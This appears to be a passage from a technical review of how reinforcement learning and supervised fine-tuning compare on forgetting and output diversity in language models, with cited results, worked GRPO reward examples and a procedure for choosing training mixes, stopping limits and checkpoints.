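Reinforcement learning usually damages other skills less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, some with supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They tested each version on skills such as general knowledge, programming and instruction following. Reinforcement learning left these scores almost unchanged as performance on the new task improved, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them.

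For both methods, the KL divergence between the trained and starting models, measured on the new task, predicted how much the trained model forgot. A curve fitted to this relationship explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it reweights responses the model already gives, so it tends to find the policy closest to the starting model among those that earn full reward.

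Their argument also suggests why the plain-GRPO model from the CANOE experiments lost so much. If the starting model earns the reward with probability $p$, the closest policy that always earns it has a KL divergence of $-\ln p$. For a question with the untrained Llama model's success rates on FiQA (11.4% by exact match, 59.3% by inclusion), exact match requires a move of at least $-\ln0.114\approx2.17$, compared with 0.52 for inclusion. Choosing the closest policy gives little protection when the reward rules out most of the model's usual correct answers. (This is an inference from the theory, and none of the tests in *RL's Razor* measured the quality of long text.)

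Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, confirmed that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, using Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. GRPO gave similar results with a KL penalty (coefficient 0.05) and without one, except for Llama models trained on instruction following, so the penalty was not the main reason for the low forgetting. Models also forgot much less with supervised fine-tuning when they generated new training examples at the start of each pass through the data.

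Luo and colleagues found more forgetting when they trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five tasks in a row. The table shows average accuracy right after training on each task and again after the last task.

| Method | After each task | At the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
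| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| Their method (CPO) | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |

GRPO lost about half as much as supervised fine-tuning, which fits the claim that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but not the stronger claim that it causes hardly any. The KL penalty helped this model, although Luo and colleagues report no consistent benefit across the three model sizes they tested. CPO identifies the weights that changed most during each task and penalises later changes to them. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights helped very little.

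All five tasks had short answers. Luo and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward for any output under 20 words to keep the model from collapsing into very short responses. A trainer who uses this rule should count only the words in the answer field.

### Loss of variety

Training can also make a model's responses to the same prompt more alike. In mathematics, researchers look for this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If the first attempt becomes more likely to be correct but pass@k falls for large $k$, the model is probably producing a narrower range of solutions than before. Phan and colleagues cite several cases of this.

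This mostly did not happen in Yin's runs. Over three years of AIME problems, pass@32 rose from 33.3% to 38.9% after maths training with a verifier and to 36.7% after chat training. On the 2026 problems alone, it fell from 36.7% to 30.0% after maths training and 26.7% after chat training, but that is a drop of only two and three problems out of 30. Pass@k also doesn't measure whether a model's stories or explanations have become repetitive.

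A KL penalty on the training prompts does help here, and the factor $e^{R/\beta}$ in the formula for the ideal policy shows by how much. If two equally likely stories have rewards of 0.7 and 0.6, the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\beta=0.1$, and about 22,000 times as likely with $\beta=0.01$. With no penalty, the ideal policy never writes the other story.

A trainer can also reward variety directly. Suppose that three of four stories in a group are nearly the same, with a quality of 0.8, and the fourth is different, with a quality of 0.7. Under GRPO, the similar stories get an advantage of +0.58 and the different one gets −1.73. If the trainer multiplies each story's quality by $0.8+0.2d$, where $d$ is the share of the other stories that differ from that story, the similar stories score 0.693 and the different one scores 0.700, so the different one gets the positive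 advantage.

Multiplying is safer than adding a bonus, because a meaningless response with a quality of 0 still scores 0. But giving $d$ too much weight can favor weaker writing. If the reward were quality times $d$, a different story with a quality of only 0.3 would beat the common ones, which would score 0.27. For factual text, $d$ should reflect differences in structure or emphasis, since rewarding different facts would encourage the model to make them up. The example only shows how such a reward works. Testing whether it improves long-form writing would require an experiment with human readers.

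### Choosing a mix, a stopping point and a checkpoint

No experiment has tested a complete procedure for this. The following one combines the results above with the long-form measures that detect damage.

1. **Set a baseline.** Measure the starting model on short answers and on the long-form tasks users will request. Train a small pilot twice with different seeds to see how much the scores vary.
2. **Start with half the prompts open-ended.** Include the actual formats users need, such as summaries, because general chat requests may not protect them. Then try a quarter and three quarters. Keep the number of long-form rollouts in view, since a smaller share over more updates can provide the same practice.
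3. **Compare the size of the updates.** Log the spread of advantages separately for each task, and rescale the rewards if one task dominates.
4. **Prefer one mixed stage.** If the software requires separate stages, run a short trial of each order and use varied questions in any verifier stage that follows writing.
5. **Measure drift on long-form prompts.** Add a KL penalty on the starting model's own long answers if quality falls despite the mix.
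6. **Fix the stopping limits in advance.** For example, stop if coverage falls by more than the spread between pilot runs, or if average answer length falls below 85% of the baseline, at two evaluations in a row.
7. **Choose among the checkpoints that meet every limit.** Take the one with the best short-answer score, then test it once on prompts that played no part in the choice.

The second evaluation in step 6 guards against stopping too early. After 20 updates, the model trained on Yin's mixture of web and chat prompts scored 46.3% on programming, below the base model's 58.5%. By 40 updates it had reached 80.5%, and its AlpacaEval score had risen from 10.6% to 39.5%. A rule that ended training at the first large drop would have stopped this run before it recovered.

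The last checkpoint isn't always the best. In the run on web questions with a verifier, the GPQA science score fell from 53.5% after 20 updates to 38.9% at the end, while the AlpacaEval score rose from 27.6% to 35.1%. Which checkpoint to keep depends on the limit the trainer set for each score.

Step 7 uses fresh prompts because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest win rate on 300 prompts would overstate the true rate by about 4 points on average. Checkpoints from one run share prompts and most of their training, so the actual overestimate is smaller, but it can still hide a modest loss in writing quality.
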